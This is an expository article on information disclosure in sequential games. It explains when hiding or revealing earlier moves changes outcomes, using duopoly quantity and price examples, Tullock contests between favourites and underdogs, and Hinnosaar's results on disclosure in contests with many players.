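# When it pays to hide earlier moves: disclosure of players' actions in sequential games

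## What hiding a move means, and why more information can hurt

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Often the parties act in turn, and someone outside the game controls how much later parties see of earlier moves. The organiser of a prize contest can post entries as they arrive or keep them sealed until the deadline. A regulator can require firms to publish the capacity they have built. A crowdfunding platform can show or hide what earlier backers gave, and a mediator can pass one side's offer to the other or withhold it.

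Before play begins, the designer announces a disclosure rule to further some goal. The rule sets which earlier actions each player will observe and in how much detail. An action is hidden if later players do not observe it before they choose. Under partial disclosure, they learn only part of what was done, for instance that an earlier bid was above 100 but not how far above.

In a game with several players, a designer can get better results by hiding some information, even though we might expect players who see more to choose better. A table with four cells is enough to show how.

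### The order of moves and what players see

Börgers (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, defines a game by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each, which gives that player's payoff for every combination of actions. One player's action can therefore raise another's payoff, which is a positive externality, or lower it, which is a negative externality. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available given the others' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

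That definition leaves out timing. To include it, theorists draw the game as a tree and represent what a player doesn't know with an information set, a group of points in the tree that the player cannot tell apart. In a game where a leader moves once and then a follower moves once, a follower who sees the leader's action has a separate information set for each action he might have taken, and she can plan a different reply to each. If the designer hides the leader's action, all the points where she might move form one information set, and she must choose a single action for all of them. With $m$ possible actions for the leader and $n$ for the follower, she has $n^m$ plans when she sees his move and only $n$ when she does not. If she learns only which of $k$ groups his action belongs to, she has $n^k$.

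When the first move is hidden, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, as if they moved simultaneously. Each pair of choices also leads to the same payoffs as in the simultaneous game, so the two games are strategically the same and have the same Nash equilibria. Open Yale Courses' lecture summary *Imperfect information* explains that "it is information, not time per se, that matters."

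People do not always behave as this equivalence implies. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, reported three experiments, on public goods, shared resources and pure coordination, in which the order of play changed behaviour even though the games were strategically equivalent. One likely reason is that some games have several equilibria, and the order of play can lead players to expect a particular one. In an example from *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, two people each choose between a concert and a soccer match, and it is an equilibrium for both to go to the concert or for both to go to the match. If both know that player 1 moves first and could already have chosen the concert, meeting there becomes the more likely outcome, even though player 2 does not see player 1's choice. Timing cannot have this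 effect in a game with only one equilibrium.

### One table under two disclosure rules

Two growers bring the same crop to market. The price per crate is 12 minus the total number of crates, and growing costs nothing. The leader can bring 4 or 6 crates, and the follower can bring 3 or 4. Each cell gives the leader's profit and then the follower's.

| | Follower brings 3 | Follower brings 4 |
|---|---|---|
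| **Leader brings 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| **Leader brings 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

Suppose first that the designer hides the leader's move. If the follower brings 3 crates, the leader earns 20 by bringing 4 and 18 by bringing 6. If she brings 4, he earns 16 by bringing 4 and 12 by bringing 6. So he does better by bringing 4 in both cases. The follower can work this out, so she also brings 4, which earns her 16 instead of the 15 she would earn by bringing 3. The leader earns 16 too.

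Now suppose the follower sees how many crates he brings before she decides, and he knows she will. If he brings 4, her best response is 4 and he earns 16. If he brings 6, her best response is 3, which earns her 9 instead of the 8 she would get from bringing 4, and he earns 18. So he brings 6, and her profit falls from 16 to 9 even though she has more information.

The example limits each grower to two quantities only for convenience. If the growers could bring any amount, they would still settle on 4 and 4 with the move hidden, and on 6 and 3 with it visible. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) introduces the problem with this standard duopoly example.

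The leader brings 6 instead of 4 only because the follower will see his choice and respond to it, which is a commitment effect. The follower brings 3 instead of 4 because she sees his choice, which is part of the competition effect, or how later players' choices change once they see earlier ones. Actions are strategic substitutes when a player does less as another does more, as here, and strategic complements when a player does more as another does more. Prices are strategic complements for two shops that each cut prices when the other does.

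The follower could try to protect herself by vowing to bring 4 crates whatever she sees. If the leader believed her, he would bring 4 too, and neither could gain by deviating, so this is also a Nash equilibrium of the visible game. But she would not want to carry out her threat if the leader had already brought 6, because she would earn more by bringing 3. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, she "cannot credibly ignore" what she has seen. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which strategies are best replies after every history of play that players can observe, including histories that never occur in equilibrium. In the visible game, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that the leader brings 6 and the follower brings 3.

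### Why a lone decision maker is safe

The follower's loss looks odd because more information can't lower the expected payoff of someone who decides alone. Let $s$ be an unknown fact, such as tomorrow's weather, and $u(a,s)$ the payoff from action $a$. A person who learns $s$ before acting can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max_a u(a,s)]$, the average of the best payoffs in each state. A person who doesn't learn $s$ can expect at most $\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$, the payoff from the one action that does best on average. The first is never smaller than the second, because the informed person can take that same action in every state.

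The statistician David Blackwell proved the general version for noisy signals. If one signal is a copy of another with noise added, no one who acts alone can do better with the noisy copy than with the original. Someone with the original could add the noise privately, say by rolling dice, and so achieve anything the noisy copy allows.

That argument assumes that the rest of the world doesn't change when the decision maker learns something. This is true of the weather, but rivals may act differently. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as a main difference between competitive and other decisions, since competitors are a part of the environment that may change when someone investigates another part of it. In the table, the follower can still plan to "bring 4 whatever he does" after the designer lets her look, but the leader no longer has a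 reason to bring 4.

Seeing the leader's move hurts her only because he knows she will see it. Suppose she sees how many crates he brings, but he doesn't know she can. He brings 4 as before, she sees this and brings 4, and she still earns 16. Open Yale Courses (2008) states the same condition, that more information can hurt you if other players know you will have it and change their behaviour.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that the usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games. He argued that both situations should be placed inside one larger game, and proved that a player cannot then be worse off if only that player's information improves. For example, if chance decides whether the follower sees the leader's move, and the leader never learns the result, the leader's choice is the same in both cases and seeing it cannot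 harm the follower. This is a sound defence of information as such, but it is of little help to a player under a disclosure rule. The designer announces the rule to everybody, so hiding and showing moves produce two different games.

*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which information helps every player, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who does not, or hurts both. In the growers' game, it helps only the player who does not receive it, since the leader gains 2 from what the follower learns. Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are the one class in which information cannot hurt the player who receives it, provided the players share common beliefs. In such a game, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. New information gives her more plans to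 choose from and removes none, so this guarantee cannot fall.

Bertschinger and colleagues obtained a more general result with a looser definition of "less information". They measured information as a single number, such as the average amount by which a signal shifts beliefs. Generically, in every game, including zero-sum games, some small change to a player's signal lowers that number and raises her payoff, provided that nothing restricts how the signal may change. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the change need not be a garbling. The new signal can carry less information overall but more relevant information. A designer may therefore have no natural way to rank two partial disclosure rules. For example, the follower learns something from "above or below 5" that can't be learned from "odd or even", and vice versa.

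### Hidden moves and hidden facts

Much of the early work on harmful information concerned facts about the world. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described a community of identical people who own corn today and claims to corn next year, when the harvest will be either good or bad. If only one person learns which it will be, that person can sell the claims that will prove worthless at the old prices, and their expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21. Prices don't change when a single person trades, so Blackwell's reasoning applies. If everyone learns, prices adjust at once, nobody trades, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

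Public news can do harm when people own different things. An announcement made before the market opens settles who is rich and who is poor before anyone can trade the risk away. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet. He added that where people can also invest in production, the news helps them invest in the right thing, and this gain must be weighed against the added risk.

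In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) studied a more active outsider, the "maven", who does not play the game but knows something relevant to the players and chooses what to tell them. This makes the maven an early version of the designer. They asked which outcomes the maven could make the only Nash equilibrium through this choice, and used the answer to calculate what the maven's information is worth.

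Players may not anticipate this harm. Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, ran two-bidder sealed-bid auctions with 124 subjects recruited in Berkeley. The higher bidder won and paid their own bid. Some pairs saw both bidders' valuations of the object, and others saw only their own. The less informed pairs earned more, as theory predicts, because bidders who know each other's valuations compete their profits away. Yet when asked beforehand, about half the subjects preferred the rule that revealed both valuations and were willing to pay for it. A designer who asks players whether they want openness may therefore learn little about whether it will benefit them.

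What economists call information design still usually deals with facts of this kind. *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, for example, studies how a designer can steer players' beliefs about the state of the world, and about one another's beliefs, by choosing what to disclose. Moves differ from such facts because a rule about disclosing them changes the moves themselves. The leader went from 4 crates to 6 because the follower was going to count them, whereas a harvest is the same size whether or not someone publishes the forecast. *Sequential Information Design* (Doval and Ely, 2020) comes closer to this problem, since it lets both the players' information and the order of play vary.

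### The designer's promise and the designer's goal

The analysis assumes that the designer announces the rule in advance and keeps to it. Suppose the designer wants as many crates as possible at the market and has promised to show the leader's move. The leader brings 6. The designer would now like to hide the number, because a follower who still believed it was 4 would bring 4 crates instead of 3, for a total of 10 rather than 9. A follower who suspects this will start to draw conclusions from the designer's silence, and the analysis must then treat the designer as another player and explain the designer's behaviour too. Audits, contracts, software that nobody can alter mid-game or a reputation built over many contests can make the promise believable.

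Whether hiding is better depends on the designer's goal, even in the example with two growers. Buyers' surplus below is what the crates are worth to buyers minus what they pay. With this price rule, it equals half the square of the total number of crates.

| Goal | Move hidden | Move visible |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 8 | 9 |
| Leader's profit | 16 | 18 |
| Follower's profit | 16 | 9 |
| Both growers' profit | 32 | 27 |
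| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 40.5 |

A growers' association would hide the move, but a consumer agency would show it. A regulator who adds everyone's gains together would also show it, because doing so raises the sum from 64 to 67.5.

Contest organisers usually want to maximise total effort, but the players, who bear the cost of that effort, may want something else. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015), in *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, found such a conflict over disclosing facts. In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. When the value of the prize is uncertain but the cost of effort is not, and the cost function's curvature (in a standard measure) increases with effort, better public information lowers effort and leaves the players at least as well off. An organiser who wants more effort would then withhold information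 about the prize's value.

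## Two movers: the commitment effect against the competition effect

In the growers' game, the leader produced more once the follower could see his output. In other games, a leader does less when his move is visible. The direction of the change depends on whether the follower's action helps or harms the leader, and on whether she does more or less when he does more.

### The leader's problem with and without an audience

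Let $x$ be the leader's action, $y$ the follower's action, and $u(x,y)$ the leader's payoff. Suppose that both players choose from a continuous range, that payoffs are smooth, and that the follower has a single best response, $R(x)$, to each $x$.

If the designer hides his move, the leader takes $y$ as given, because nothing he does can change it. His first-order condition is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0,$$

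and in equilibrium $y=R(x)$. If the designer shows his move, and the follower sees it without error, each $x$ brings the reply $R(x)$. The leader then maximises $U(x)=u(x,R(x))$, a function that Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, also use to analyse leadership. The chain rule gives

$$U'(x)=\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}\,R'(x)=0.$$

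The extra term is the effect of the follower's action on the leader's payoff times the slope of her response. At the hidden equilibrium $\partial u/\partial x$ is zero, so only the extra term remains. If it is positive, the leader gains by raising his action slightly above its hidden level, and if $U$ has a single peak, his visible action is higher than his hidden one. This commitment effect vanishes if her action doesn't affect his payoff or if she doesn't respond to his action.

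The competition effect can be signed without calculus. Write $(x^H,y^H)$ for the hidden outcome and $(x^V,y^V)$ for the visible one. A visible leader could always choose $x^H$ and receive the reply $y^H$, so $u(x^V,y^V)\ge u(x^H,y^H)$. And since $x^H$ is his best reply to $y^H$, $u(x^H,y^H)\ge u(x^V,y^H)$. Together these give

$$u(x^V,y^V)\ge u(x^V,y^H).$$

So if the leader's action is held at $x^V$, he is at least as well off with what the follower does after seeing it as with what she does when his action is hidden. If her action harms him, she does the same amount or less of it under visibility, and if it helps him, she does the same amount or more. The first inequality also shows that visibility never makes the leader worse off.

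| Follower's action | Her response to more from him | Leader's visible action | Follower's action once she sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms him | Falls | Higher | Lower | Quantities; a contest with the favourite first |
| Harms him | Rises | Lower | Lower | A contest with the underdog first |
| Helps him | Rises | Higher | Higher | Prices |
| Helps him | Falls | Lower | Higher | Contributions to a shared good |

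If the leader's and follower's actions either both help or both harm the other player, the follower gains from the leader's action being visible when her best response increases with his action, and loses when it decreases. For instance, when the underdog leads a contest, the favorite would respond to more effort with more of her own, so he exerts less, which benefits her.

The designer may care about the sum of the two actions. If the leader changes his action by a small amount $\Delta x$, the sum changes by about $(1+R')\Delta x$, where $R'$ is the slope of the follower's response. When this slope is between $-1$ and $0$, she offsets only part of his change.

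### Quantities

Two firms with no costs sell at the price $1-Q$, where $Q$ is their total output. This is the growers' market with output counted in units of 12 crates. The leader produces $x$ and the follower produces $y$, so the leader's profit is $x(1-x-y)$ and the follower's best response is $R(x)=(1-x)/2$. Each extra unit the follower produces lowers the leader's profit by $x$, and the follower cuts half a unit for each unit the leader adds, so the extra term is $(-x)(-\tfrac12)=x/2$.

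When the first move is hidden, the outputs of 4 crates each are now 1/3 each, which economists call the Cournot outcome. Consumer surplus is 2/9, industry profit is 2/9, and total welfare, the sum of the two, is 4/9. When the move is visible, the outputs of 6 and 3 crates are now 1/2 and 1/4, the Stackelberg outcome. Consumer surplus rises to 9/32, industry profit falls to 3/16, and total welfare rises to 15/32.

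The effect of visibility depends heavily on how closely the firms compete. The duopoly that Bizzotto and colleagues analyse includes this example as a special case, with one parameter for how different the products are and another for returns to scale. Suppose an extra unit from a firm's rival lowers the firm's price by only half as much as an extra unit of its own. Each unit the follower produces then harms the leader half as much, and the follower responds half as strongly, so the extra term shrinks to a quarter of its previous size, $x/8$. Visibility now raises the leader's output only from 0.40 to 0.43.

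Returns to scale can change who benefits from disclosure. In one of their cases, each firm's marginal cost falls as it produces more. Both firms produce 5/11 when the move is hidden, but when it is visible, the leader produces 1 and the follower nothing. Visibility raises consumer surplus from 0.41 to 0.50 because total output is larger. It also raises industry profit from 0.25 to 0.40 because one large firm produces more cheaply than two smaller ones. Only the follower loses. A trade association that cared only about total profit would show the move in this market and hide it in the first.

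### Prices

Now suppose two shops with no costs set prices. A shop that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ sells $1-p+q/2$ units. Its best response to $q$ is $1/2+q/4$, so each shop charges more when the other does. If the leader raises his price, the follower raises its price too, which sends customers to the leader. The extra term in his first-order condition is $(p/2)(1/4)=p/8$, which is again positive, though for different reasons.

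If the leader's price is hidden, both shops charge 2/3. If the follower can see it, the leader charges 5/7 (about 0.714) and the follower charges 19/28 (about 0.679). The follower slightly undercuts the leader, and both sells and earns more than the leader does.

| | Quantities, hidden | Quantities, visible | Prices, hidden | Prices, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.444 | 0.446 |
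| Follower's profit | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Industry profit | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Total welfare | 0.444 | 0.469 | 1.778 | 1.757 |

Customers pay more at both shops when the first price is visible, so a consumer agency would want to hide it. In the first quantity example, the agency would want to show the move. The shops' preferences reverse as well, since both earn more when the price is visible, and the follower gains most. A regulator who knows only that one firm moves before another therefore can't tell whether publishing the first move will help buyers, because that also depends on what the firms are choosing.

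### A contest between a favourite and an underdog

The quantity and price examples each have a response that slopes one way throughout. In a Tullock contest the slope changes sign. Let the leader value the prize at $v_1$ and the follower at $v_2$. If they exert efforts $x$ and $y$, the leader's expected payoff is

$$v_1\frac{x}{x+y}-x.$$

The follower's first-order condition is $v_2x/(x+y)^2=1$, so she chooses $y$ to bring total effort to $x+y=\sqrt{v_2x}$. Her response is $R(x)=\sqrt{v_2x}-x$ until $x$ reaches $v_2$, after which she gives up. This response rises until $x=v_2/4$, where her effort equals the leader's, and then falls. While she is ahead, extra effort from the leader makes the contest closer and raises the marginal value of her own effort, so she exerts more. Once she is behind, it makes the contest more one-sided and discourages her, so she exerts less.

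The favourite is the player whose chance of winning is above one half when both move simultaneously, and the underdog is the player whose chance is below. Here the favourite is the player who values the prize more. Dixit (1987) showed in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* that a favourite who can commit first chooses more effort than in the simultaneous game, and an underdog chooses less. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) explain in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* that this follows from the signs in the table of four cases: each player's effort harms the other, and when the rival's effort rises, the favourite responds with more effort and the underdog with less.

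For the Tullock contest, Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, sets out the exact efforts, which Leininger derived in 1993. With the leader's effort hidden, total effort is

$$\frac{v_1v_2}{v_1+v_2}.$$

When the follower can see the leader's effort $x$, the leader maximises $U(x)=v_1\sqrt{x/v_2}-x$. If $v_1$ is at most $2v_2$, he chooses $x=v_1^2/(4v_2)$ and total effort is $v_1/2$. If $v_1$ is larger, he exerts $v_2$ and the follower exerts nothing, so total effort is $v_2$.

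Total effort is $\sqrt{v_2x}$ for any visible $x$ up to $v_2$, so it rises with the leader's effort. If he increases his effort, she may reduce hers, but by less than his increase. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2024) extends this result to contests among many identical players. Visibility raises total effort when $v_1/2>v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$, which simplifies to $v_1>v_2$. A designer who wants to maximize total effort should show the first move if the favourite makes it and hide it if the underdog does.

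The rule still holds when the follower drops out. If the leader values the prize at 300 and the follower values it at 100, total effort is 75 when the leader's move is hidden. When the move is visible, total effort rises to 100, all of it from the leader. An organiser who wants entries from both contestants, or an audience that wants a close match, might still prefer the move to be hidden.

If the two values are equal, the designer is indifferent because both players exert effort equal to a quarter of the prize's value under either rule. The follower's response is flat at that point, and the leader gains nothing by moving away from it. *Commitment in symmetric contests* (Possajennikov, 2009) proves that commitment cannot raise a player's payoff in a broad class of symmetric two-player contests, although it can when there are more players.

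Suppose the favourite values the prize at 60 and the underdog at 40.

| | First move hidden | Favourite first, visible | Underdog first, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite's effort | 14.4 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Underdog's effort | 9.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Total effort | 24 | 30 | 20 |
| Favourite's chance of winning | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Favourite's expected payoff | 21.6 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Underdog's expected payoff | 6.4 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

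*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested such contests in the laboratory. Favourites who moved first exerted more effort than in the simultaneous equilibrium, and underdogs often chose the best response to what they saw. Players also spent significantly more relative to the prize when there was a first mover to observe, which fits the middle column, but the paper describes behaviour overall as only partly consistent with the theory.

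### If the players choose who goes first

So far the order of moves has been fixed. Suppose instead that each player first announces whether they will act early or late, and that an early move is visible to a player who acts late. If both choose the same time, they move simultaneously.

With the values of 60 and 40, the underdog should go early whatever the favourite does. If the favourite goes late, the underdog gets 6.7 by going early and 6.4 by also going late. If the favourite goes early, the underdog gets 6.4 by going early and 2.5 by waiting. The favourite expects the underdog to go early, so it waits, which gives it 26.7 instead of 21.6. The underdog therefore moves first, both players do better than in the simultaneous contest, and total effort falls to 20.

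Dixit had shown what a favourite would do if it moved first. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (2008), a comment on Dixit first published in 1992, Baik and Shogren showed that the favourite would decline to move first, and Leininger independently showed the same. Leininger's theorems concern rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a favour such as a monopoly licence. In that setting, lower spending also benefits everyone outside the contest. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) restates the result that the weaker player leads and total outlays are lower than in the simultaneous contest.

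A designer who publishes efforts and lets contestants choose when to move therefore gets the lowest total effort in the table. That suits a government trying to limit wasteful lobbying, but the organiser of a research prize would do better to keep the entries secret, or to make the favourite go first and publish that entry.

The same timing game has different outcomes in the two markets. A quantity-setting firm earns 0.125 as leader, 0.111 if both move together and 0.063 as follower, so each firm moves early whatever the other does, and the result is the Cournot outcome. Publishing early output then changes nothing, because neither firm waits to see it. When shops set prices, each prefers following to leading, and leading to moving simultaneously. Either shop may end up going first, and the theory doesn't determine which.

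Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi showed that the results for contests depend on a fixed prize. They let effort shrink the prize, as it does when rivals divert resources from production to fighting over what they produce. For example, suppose two players each have one unit of resources and spend $x$ and $y$ of it on fighting. The rest produces a joint output of $\sqrt{(1-x)(1-y)}$, and each player's chance of winning all of it equals their share of the total spent on fighting. When one player fights more, the other's resources become less productive, so the other gives up less output by fighting and their best response is to fight more too. Both players respond this way, even though they are equally matched.

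With the first move hidden, each player in this example spends half their resources on fighting, and output is 0.50. With it visible, the leader spends about 0.39 and the follower 0.48, and output rises to 0.56. Expected payoffs rise from 0.25 each to 0.26 for the leader and 0.31 for the follower. Both players therefore prefer disclosure, whereas equal players were indifferent to it with a fixed prize. More generally, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi found that when effort shrinks the prize, players may choose to move simultaneously, and that a favourite may choose to lead. In *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Contests with Positive Spillovers*, they found that players may also choose simultaneous moves when effort has positive externalities.

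### When nobody knows who the favourite will be

A designer often has to announce the disclosure rule before learning which contestant is stronger. Morgan (2003), in *Sequential Contests*, studied two contestants who are identical at that stage and learn their values later. He concluded that both can expect to do better in a sequential contest, where the second mover sees the first move. If they choose the order themselves, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is sequential. Ludwig reports that Morgan also found higher expected total effort, so the designer gains too.

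Players can exert more effort when the first move is visible and still be better off, because the prize goes more often to the person who values it more. If the values are again 60 and 40, and either player is equally likely to be the favourite, total effort with a visible move is 30 when the favourite leads and 20 when the underdog does. The average is 25, compared with 24 when the move is hidden. The favourite's chance of winning rises from 60% with a hidden move to an average of about 71% with a visible one, which adds about 2.2 to the expected value of the prize to its winner. The extra effort offsets one unit of that gain, and the contestants share the rest. Each one's expected payoff rises from 14 to about 14.6, whether they lead or follow.

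The gain in effort disappears if the values can be very far apart. Once one value is more than double the other, a favourite who visibly moves first needs only enough effort to make the underdog quit, and raising the favourite's value further does not increase that effort. With values of 160 and 40, for example, total effort is 32 when the first move is hidden. When it is visible, total effort is 40 if the favourite leads and 20 if the underdog leads, an average of 30. Leininger's formulas imply that the average is lower under visibility whenever the higher value is more than three times the lower one. The contestants still gain from visibility in this example, but a designer who wants to maximise effort should hide the move.

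Ludwig also considered players who know their own value but not their rival's. If each player's value is independently 60 or 40 with equal probability, Ludwig's formulas give expected total effort of 24.5 when the first move is hidden, whether or not the players know each other's values. When the first move is visible, expected total effort is 25 if values are public and 25.3 if they are private. It is higher with private values because a strong leader who isn't sure the follower is weak commits less heavily, and a weak follower tries harder when there is less effort to beat. An organiser who wants effort would therefore like to reveal the first contestant's effort but conceal both contestants' values, while the contestants would prefer to know the effort and the values.

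When values are private, the leader and follower can also disagree about disclosure. The leader always expects to gain from having the move shown, but the follower gains only if the players' values are unlikely to be similar. Ludwig derives these results for cases in which the follower still competes whatever her value.

### When contestants can add effort later

The underdog's advantage from leading depends on being unable to add effort later. *Contests with multiple rounds* (Yildirim 2005) drops the assumption that each contestant acts only once. Players can add effort in a second round after seeing each other's first-round effort, but they cannot take effort back.

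With values of 60 and 40, the underdog can no longer hold the total down to 20 when there is a second round. That outcome required the underdog to stop at 6.7 while the favourite exerted 13.3. But the underdog's best reply to 13.3 is 9.8, so the underdog would add more in the second round. The favourite knows this, so a promise to stop at 6.7 is not credible.

A large early effort by the favourite is credible because it can't be taken back. After exerting 22.5 and seeing the underdog exert 7.5, the favourite would prefer to have exerted only 13.7, but it is too late to reduce the effort. The outcome with a total of 30 is therefore still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the underdog exerts 9.6 in the first round. The favourite can't discourage effort that has already been made, and does best with 14.4, as in the hidden contest. Further equilibria lie between these two, and in each of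 them the underdog makes a best reply to the favourite's total. Total effort across all these equilibria ranges from 24 to 30. Showing the first round therefore cannot reduce total effort below its hidden level here, whereas showing a single, final move by the underdog reduces it to 20.

In an all-pay auction, the higher total bid always wins and both players pay what they bid. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied a two-round version with a prize worth 1 to both players. They proved that expected total bids equal 1 in every equilibrium where first-round bids are not random, whether the designer reveals those bids exactly, reveals only whether each was above some cutoff, or reveals nothing.

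The two effects cancel exactly. Suppose one player bids $h$ in the first round, the other bids zero, and both see these bids. In the second round, each player adds nothing with probability $h$ and otherwise raises their total to an amount drawn uniformly between $h$ and 1. The early bidder's expected total is $(1+h^2)/2$ and the other's is $(1-h^2)/2$. With a head start of 0.3, these are 0.545 and 0.455. Compared with no head start, the early bidder's expected total rises by $h^2/2$, and discouragement lowers the other's by the same amount.

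Goel and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with full disclosure, disclosure of who was ahead, and two cutoff rules. Subjects bid more than the theory predicts, by similar amounts under all four rules, and the rule had no statistically significant effect on total bids. Discouragement was weaker than predicted and appeared only when the head start was large enough. Subjects who had spent more in the first round tended to bid more in the second, as if trying to recover what they had spent.

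## Contests with many movers: each disclosure raises total effort

If two equal contestants compete for a prize, total effort is the same whether or not the designer discloses the first one's move. Hinnosaar proved that with three or more contestants, each additional disclosure of past effort raises the total. A designer who cares only about total effort should therefore disclose everything to maximize it or nothing to minimize it.

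In Hinnosaar's model, $n$ identical contestants arrive one after another, and each chooses an effort once, on arrival. They compete in a Tullock contest for a prize worth 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. A contestant who exerts $x_i$ when total effort is $X$ therefore expects

$$\frac{x_i}{X}-x_i .$$

Before anyone arrives, the designer fixes when to announce the total effort so far. These announcements divide the contestants into groups whose members all have the same information, so a list of group sizes describes the disclosure rule. With three contestants, (3) means the designer announces nothing until the contest is over. Under (1,2), the designer announces the first contestant's effort, and the other two then act without seeing each other's. Under (1,1,1), each contestant sees all earlier efforts.

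### Solving the contest backwards from its total

The usual way to solve a sequential game is to find the last player's best response, substitute it into the previous player's problem, and work back to the first player. In these contests, the algebra soon becomes unmanageable. With three contestants, the second one's best response contains square roots inside cube roots. Hinnosaar showed that with five, no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can express it.

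Hinnosaar's method inverts the best responses. Suppose total effort is $X$ and everyone who moved after group $t$ chose a best response. Then $f_t(X)$ is the cumulative effort that the contestants must have reached once group $t$ had moved.

Take three contestants and let every effort be visible. The third sees the combined effort $X_2$ of the first two. Choosing an effort is the same as choosing the final total, so the third contestant maximises $(X-X_2)(1/X-1)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X_2/X^2=1$, and so

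$$f_2(X)=X^2 .$$

If the contest ends at 0.8, for instance, the first two must have exerted 0.64 between them.

The second contestant sees the first one's effort $X_1$ and knows that the contest will end at $X$ if cumulative effort reaches $X^2$. Getting there takes an effort of $X^2-X_1$, so the second contestant maximises $(X^2-X_1)(1/X-1)$. The first-order condition is linear in $X_1$, which is what makes the method work, and it gives

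$$f_1(X)=X^2-2X\cdot X(1-X)=X^2(2X-1).$$

The first contestant starts from zero and can bring about a total of $X$ by exerting $f_1(X)$. Maximising $f_1(X)(1/X-1)$ leads to

$$X^2(6X^2-6X+1)=0 .$$

The largest solution is $X=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}\approx 0.7887$. The other positive solution, 0.2113, would need a negative effort from the first contestant.

The same step works for groups of any size. If group $t$ has $n_t$ members, then

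$$f_{t-1}(X)=f_t(X)-X(1-X)\,n_t\,f_t'(X),$$

starting from $f_T(X)=X$ after the last group. Total effort in equilibrium is the largest solution of $f_0(X)=0$. Hinnosaar's characterisation theorem says that this yields the only subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomised choices, for any number of contestants and any division into groups.

With all three efforts hidden, one step gives $f_0(X)=X-3X(1-X)=X(3X-2)$, so total effort is 2/3. If the designer shows only the first mover, two steps give $f_1(X)=X(2X-1)$ and $f_0(X)=X^2(4X-3)$, so total effort is 3/4.

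| | (3) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contestant's effort | 0.222 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.359 |
| Second contestant's effort | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.263 |
| Third contestant's effort | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| Total effort | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.789 |
| First contestant's payoff | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Second contestant's payoff | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
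| Third contestant's payoff | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.045 |

### Why later contestants cut back by less than earlier ones add

When the designer discloses the first move, the first contestant adds 0.153 to their effort, while the other two are discouraged but together cut only 0.069. The later contestants cut less than the first adds because of the payoff, which can also be written $x_i(1/X-1)$ and so rises with a contestant's own effort and falls with the total. If a contestant could lower the total by exerting more effort, they would gain on both counts and keep adding effort. No such opportunity can remain in equilibrium, so an extra unit of visible effort must raise the total.

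This argument covers only the contestant whose effort becomes visible and those who newly see it, but others adjust too. Moving from (1,2) to (1,1,1) shows the second contestant's effort to the third, but the first contestant's effort also falls, from 0.375 to 0.359. To account for these indirect effects, Hinnosaar measures the information a rule provides at several levels. $S_1$ is the number of contestants. $S_2$ is the number of pairs in which one contestant sees the other's effort. $S_3$ is the number of chains of three, in which the last contestant sees the middle one, who saw the first. In general, $S_k$ is the sum, over every choice of $k$ groups, of the product of their sizes. For the rules (3), (1,2) and (1,1,1), the counts are (3,0,0), (3,2,0) and (3,3,1).

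The equilibrium condition then becomes

$$X=\sum_k S_k\,g_k(X),\qquad g_1(X)=X(1-X),\qquad g_{k+1}(X)=-g_k'(X)\,X(1-X).$$

The weight $g_2(X)=X(1-X)(2X-1)$ reflects how strongly visible effort discourages those who see it, and the later weights do the same for longer chains. If the weights are positive near the equilibrium, total effort increases whenever some of the counts rise and none falls. This result is the information theorem. Adding an announcement changes the counts in this way, so at the old total the right-hand side exceeds the left, and $X$ has to rise to restore the balance. For example, going from (3) to (1,2) adds $2g_2(2/3)=0.148$ to the right-hand side, and the two sides are equal again at $X=0.75$.

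Two equal contestants are a special case. Their total effort is 1/2 when efforts are hidden, and $g_2(1/2)=0$, so letting one see the other's effort has no effect.

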